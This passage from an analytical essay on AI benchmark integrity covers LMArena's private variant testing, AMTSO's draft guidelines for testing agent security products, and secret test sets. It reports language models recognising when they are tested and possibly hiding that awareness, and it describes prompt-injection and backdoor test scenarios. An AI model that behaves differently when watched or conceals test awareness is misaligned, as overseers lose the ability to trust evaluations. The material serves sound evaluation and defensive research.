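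But a developer who publishes the highest score benefits from this noise. The highest of 27 independent, normally distributed scores is on average two standard errors above the mean. With an error of 11 points, the top scorer among 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it was. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gave a smaller estimate, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, because more votes reduce the error. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the size of the effect, since their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and their main text gives about 50 points from 20. As LMArena pointed out, the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between variants.

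LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. New votes do remove the gain that comes from luck, but not the gain that comes from choosing the variant Arena voters like best. Singh and colleagues tried two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and a gap that large is less likely to be due to chance.

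LMArena says that any substantial gain must therefore come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That holds if the Arena's voters want what other users want. Maverick's drop after the style adjustment suggests that developers can also gain points through formatting. Willison criticised LMArena for not addressing the main problem, that a company could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

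Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. LMArena said that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer between developers, but readers still wouldn't know how many attempts a developer had made to get its score.

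### The Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. They also wanted the Arena to treat open and closed models equally when retiring them, publish a list of retired models, and choose more fairly which models to compare.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out Arena's rules of 30 April 2026. Arena publishes a list of retired models and the code for its rankings. If it collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score just before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Once a public model's test has begun, nobody can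 stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

Under these rules, Maverick's high rank would not have stood for long. However, developers can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them at any time and receive the results privately. Even publishing just the number of variants tested would be a modest improvement, because readers could then treat the best of 27 more cautiously than a single entry.

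Results can also mislead when the right model is tested with different settings from those ordinary users get. The April rules let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A developer could choose instructions that appeal to voters but are missing from the version ordinary users get. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, no longer includes this permission.

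### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, most often in unusual scenarios. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's report on a model's tests), Anthropic reported that the model voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model's written reasoning discusses how somebody will grade or reward it.

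The trend in how often models mention being tested is not uniform. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. Forkast concluded that the model had learned to hide its awareness. Its evidence was that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about grading more often than the older model at the same level of effort. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

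Tencent's engineers could delete the list of benchmark programs they had written into their product, but a developer has no such list to delete when a model learns to recognise tests during training. The developer may not want this behaviour or know how common it is. AMTSO requires vendors to disclose features that respond to a test, but this rule helps less with AI models because a developer can disclose only what it has found. Training a model not to mention tests could make matters worse by removing the visible evidence that it recognises them.

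Testers of language models can use the antivirus testers' remedy of changing details that should not matter, such as file names. For example, they can place the same prompt injection in an obviously artificial mailbox and in a realistic one. If the model ignores the injection only in the artificial mailbox, the test with that mailbox overstates the model's resistance. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from Sonnet 4.5's results, calling them an "urgent sign" that its scenarios had to become more realistic.

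### AMTSO's guidelines for agent security products

Antivirus testers are now applying their experience to AI agents. AMTSO adopted its first guidance on the subject on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The details below are from the June draft of *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), which was open to public comment until 20 July, so the adopted wording may differ.

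The draft covers products that protect agents by screening what they read, controlling their tools or blocking their actions. Of the 14 contributors, seven worked for testing companies and six for security vendors, a more even balance than in the group behind version 1.2 of AMTSO's testing standard. None worked for a leading developer of language models. Luis Corrons, who had described vendors' tricks in 2016, was one of the contributors.

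Before testing a product, the tester does a baseline run of each attack without the product to see whether the attack can do harm. AMTSO calls a scenario active if the harm still happens, or if the tester can safely simulate the attacker's servers and confirm that it would. A scenario is inactive if, for example, a tool no longer loads or an update to the model now stops the attack. AMTSO also recommends a second baseline run after the test, because the developer may change the model during testing.

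The baseline also separates the attacks the product stops from those the model would refuse anyway. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on an agent. Without the product, the model refuses 40 and carries out 60. With the product installed, the model refuses the same 40, the product stops 45 and the other 15 succeed.

| Method of counting | Tested product | Product that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks that did no harm | 85 of 100 (85%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
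| Attacks stopped, of those that work without the product | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |

AMTSO's draft follows the second method. Testers should report the model's refusals but give the product no credit for them unless they can show that it caused them. This is hard to show for a product that works by adding warnings to the prompt. If the model refuses 40 attacks without the product and 55 with it, the product probably caused about 15 refusals, but the tester can't always tell which ones.

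Detection and prevention also count separately. A product that raises an alarm only after the agent has sent a password to the attacker has detected the attack but not prevented it. A product that misses a malicious email but stops the agent from sending the password should get full credit, because the user was not harmed. This is the reasoning behind whole-product tests of antivirus software.

An agent may respond differently to the same attack from one run to the next, so AMTSO wants testers to repeat runs and report the range of outcomes. Suppose an injection works in 60% of runs on an unprotected agent. A useless product would have a 40% chance of appearing to stop it in a single run, but only about a 1% chance of appearing to stop it in five independent runs out of five. AMTSO's draft leaves the number of runs to the tester.

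Testers should also disclose how many scenarios came from vendors, from public research and from their own staff, and avoid relying heavily on any one vendor, a rule that would have helped Cylance's customers. To test for false positives, AMTSO suggests using legitimate tasks that look risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data or a developer's request to search for passwords. Testers should report these results separately, along with any delays and requests for approval. A product that asks the user before every action may stop many attacks, but only if the request gives the user enough information to decide.

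AMTSO's draft guidance covers only part of what robustness and backdoor benchmarks need. It excludes a model's own resistance to jailbreaks when no security product is involved, and it excludes backdoors and other attacks on training unless the test exercises an agent's behaviour. Testing a backdoor that makes an agent leak files could therefore be in scope, but searching for triggers in a stored image classifier, as in TrojAI, is not.

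The draft also doesn't require adaptive attacks. AMTSO warns testers against building a collection of attacks that fits one vendor's design too closely, which is sensible when every product faces the same collection. But a laboratory could follow the whole draft and still overestimate a defence because nobody had studied it before attacking it.

### What each rule prevents and costs

AMTSO's guidance covers how to run a test, but an organiser must also decide who controls the test cases, the entries and the results. Each rule that prevents one kind of abuse has a drawback.

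| Rule | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold test cases back | Developers preparing for known cases | Outsiders can't check the cases |
| Let scores expire | Old results standing for changed systems | Repeated testing, with breaks in comparability |
| Test the released version | Golden samples | No final score on launch day |
| Let developers dispute results | Penalties for faulty cases | Delay, and an advantage for those who can pay |
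| Find independent funding | Pressure to please those tested | A smaller or less certain budget |
| Let anyone test and publish | Suppression of bad results | Damage from careless tests |

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, gives developers practice prompts for its AILuminate safety test so they can check that their systems work with it, but keeps the official prompts hidden. The practice prompts still show developers what kinds of question to expect, so a high score is better evidence of how a system handles those kinds than of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

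Antivirus laboratories repeat their tests regularly, so in practice each score lasts only until the next test. The September newsletter from AMTSO (2026) lists monthly, two-monthly and quarterly series. A fixed expiry date suits scores for AI defences less well, because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attacks that succeeded on one model usually failed on another, and a new model may also be open to attacks that the old one resisted. A score should therefore lapse when the model, the defence or the agent's tools change substantially, and after a set period even if they don't, because attackers improve.

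Testers can most easily enforce the rule on released versions when they can get the system the same way an ordinary user would. LMArena could correct Maverick's rank because Meta had released the standard version to everyone. The drawback of waiting for release is that many people choose a model in the days after its launch, before an independent result exists. LMArena's preliminary scores are a reasonable compromise if articles and advertisements also call them preliminary.

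Dispute rights need a timetable and good records. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for testing AI security products under AMTSO's general standard. The laboratory posted it on 23 March 2026 and began testing on 4 April, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) page, so vendors had 12 days to object to the method first. Objections raised after testing are harder to settle for agents than for malware, because an agent may behave differently on a second run. AMTSO's draft therefore asks testers to keep prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions. Letting every entrant file disputes for free would avoid the unequal treatment that AMTSO's standard still allows.

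LMArena earns revenue by evaluating models for AI developers and other businesses, according to the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. The Arena publicly ranks models from the same companies, which puts LMArena in a position similar to that of antivirus laboratories and of the company that owned the WildList. This doesn't show that payment has affected any rank, but readers would be better protected if each ranking stated which models came from paying customers.

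A consortium such as MLCommons spreads the cost of benchmarking among its members, but some of those members build AI systems. Government funding avoids dependence on vendors. IARPA, for example, paid for TrojAI, and NIST ran the TrojAI leaderboard on held-back models. However, a government-funded benchmark may end when its programme does, and its results may not be fully public. The US Navy's trial of malware detectors was run under an agreement not to name the products.

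Without independent results, readers have to rely on the developer's own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after rerunning evaluations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said that companies can raise scores by repeating tests under different conditions. They also complained that the system card gave hardly any details of an internal test for false statements, not even the number of questions.

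A score can change because the tester corrected its scoring method, so a change alone is not evidence of gaming. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, raised the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Llama 4 Maverick, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". The original scoring had apparently penalised correct answers for their wording. Outsiders can judge such corrections only if the publisher gives both scores and explains what changed.

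### Secret attacks and public checks

Publishing a defence while keeping the test attacks secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs's rule, because a tester can replace leaked attacks just as a user can replace a leaked key. Publishing the attacks before the test would mainly help developers prepare for those particular attacks.

Test prompts are hard to keep secret when a company runs the system under test on its own servers. A developer that serves its own model to the Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and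 uses a language model as the judge, so the gain in the Arena itself could be much smaller. The experiment still shows that seeing the prompts can help a developer do well on similar ones.

TrojAI avoided this leak by running detectors on a machine without a network connection. A tester can't do this with a closed model that is reachable only through its developer's servers. Unless the developer promises not to keep the prompts, the tester has to treat each test case as known to the developer after its first use. A large private set of cases would last longer if the tester used only a small part of it in each round.

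Secret cases also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In antivirus tests, vendors discovered faulty samples because laboratories showed them the files their products had missed. An organiser who can't show the cases to entrants could ask an independent auditor to examine a random selection. If 5% of the cases are faulty, an auditor who checks 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are faulty, the chance is about 45%. To recognise a fault, the auditor needs access to the baseline runs as well as the text of the attacks.

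The organiser can publish a hash of the complete test set before the first test and release the set when it expires. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the organiser didn't change the cases after seeing the results. A matching hash does not show that the cases were fair or that no entrant saw them early. Releasing the set lets outsiders find errors, though perhaps after buyers have acted on the scores.

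Adaptive tests need a different kind of record, because the attacks don't exist until the tester has studied the defence. If an attack succeeds, the tester can show it to the developer, who may need to run it several times because an attack that worked once can fail on the next try. Under AMTSO's draft, testers should give vendors time to fix new weaknesses before publication, or leave out details that would help attackers.

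If every attack fails, the tester has no successful attack for others to replay, so it should publish the methods tried, the time and computing spent, and the same attacker's results against defences with known weaknesses. An auditor can check the full logs without making the attacks public.
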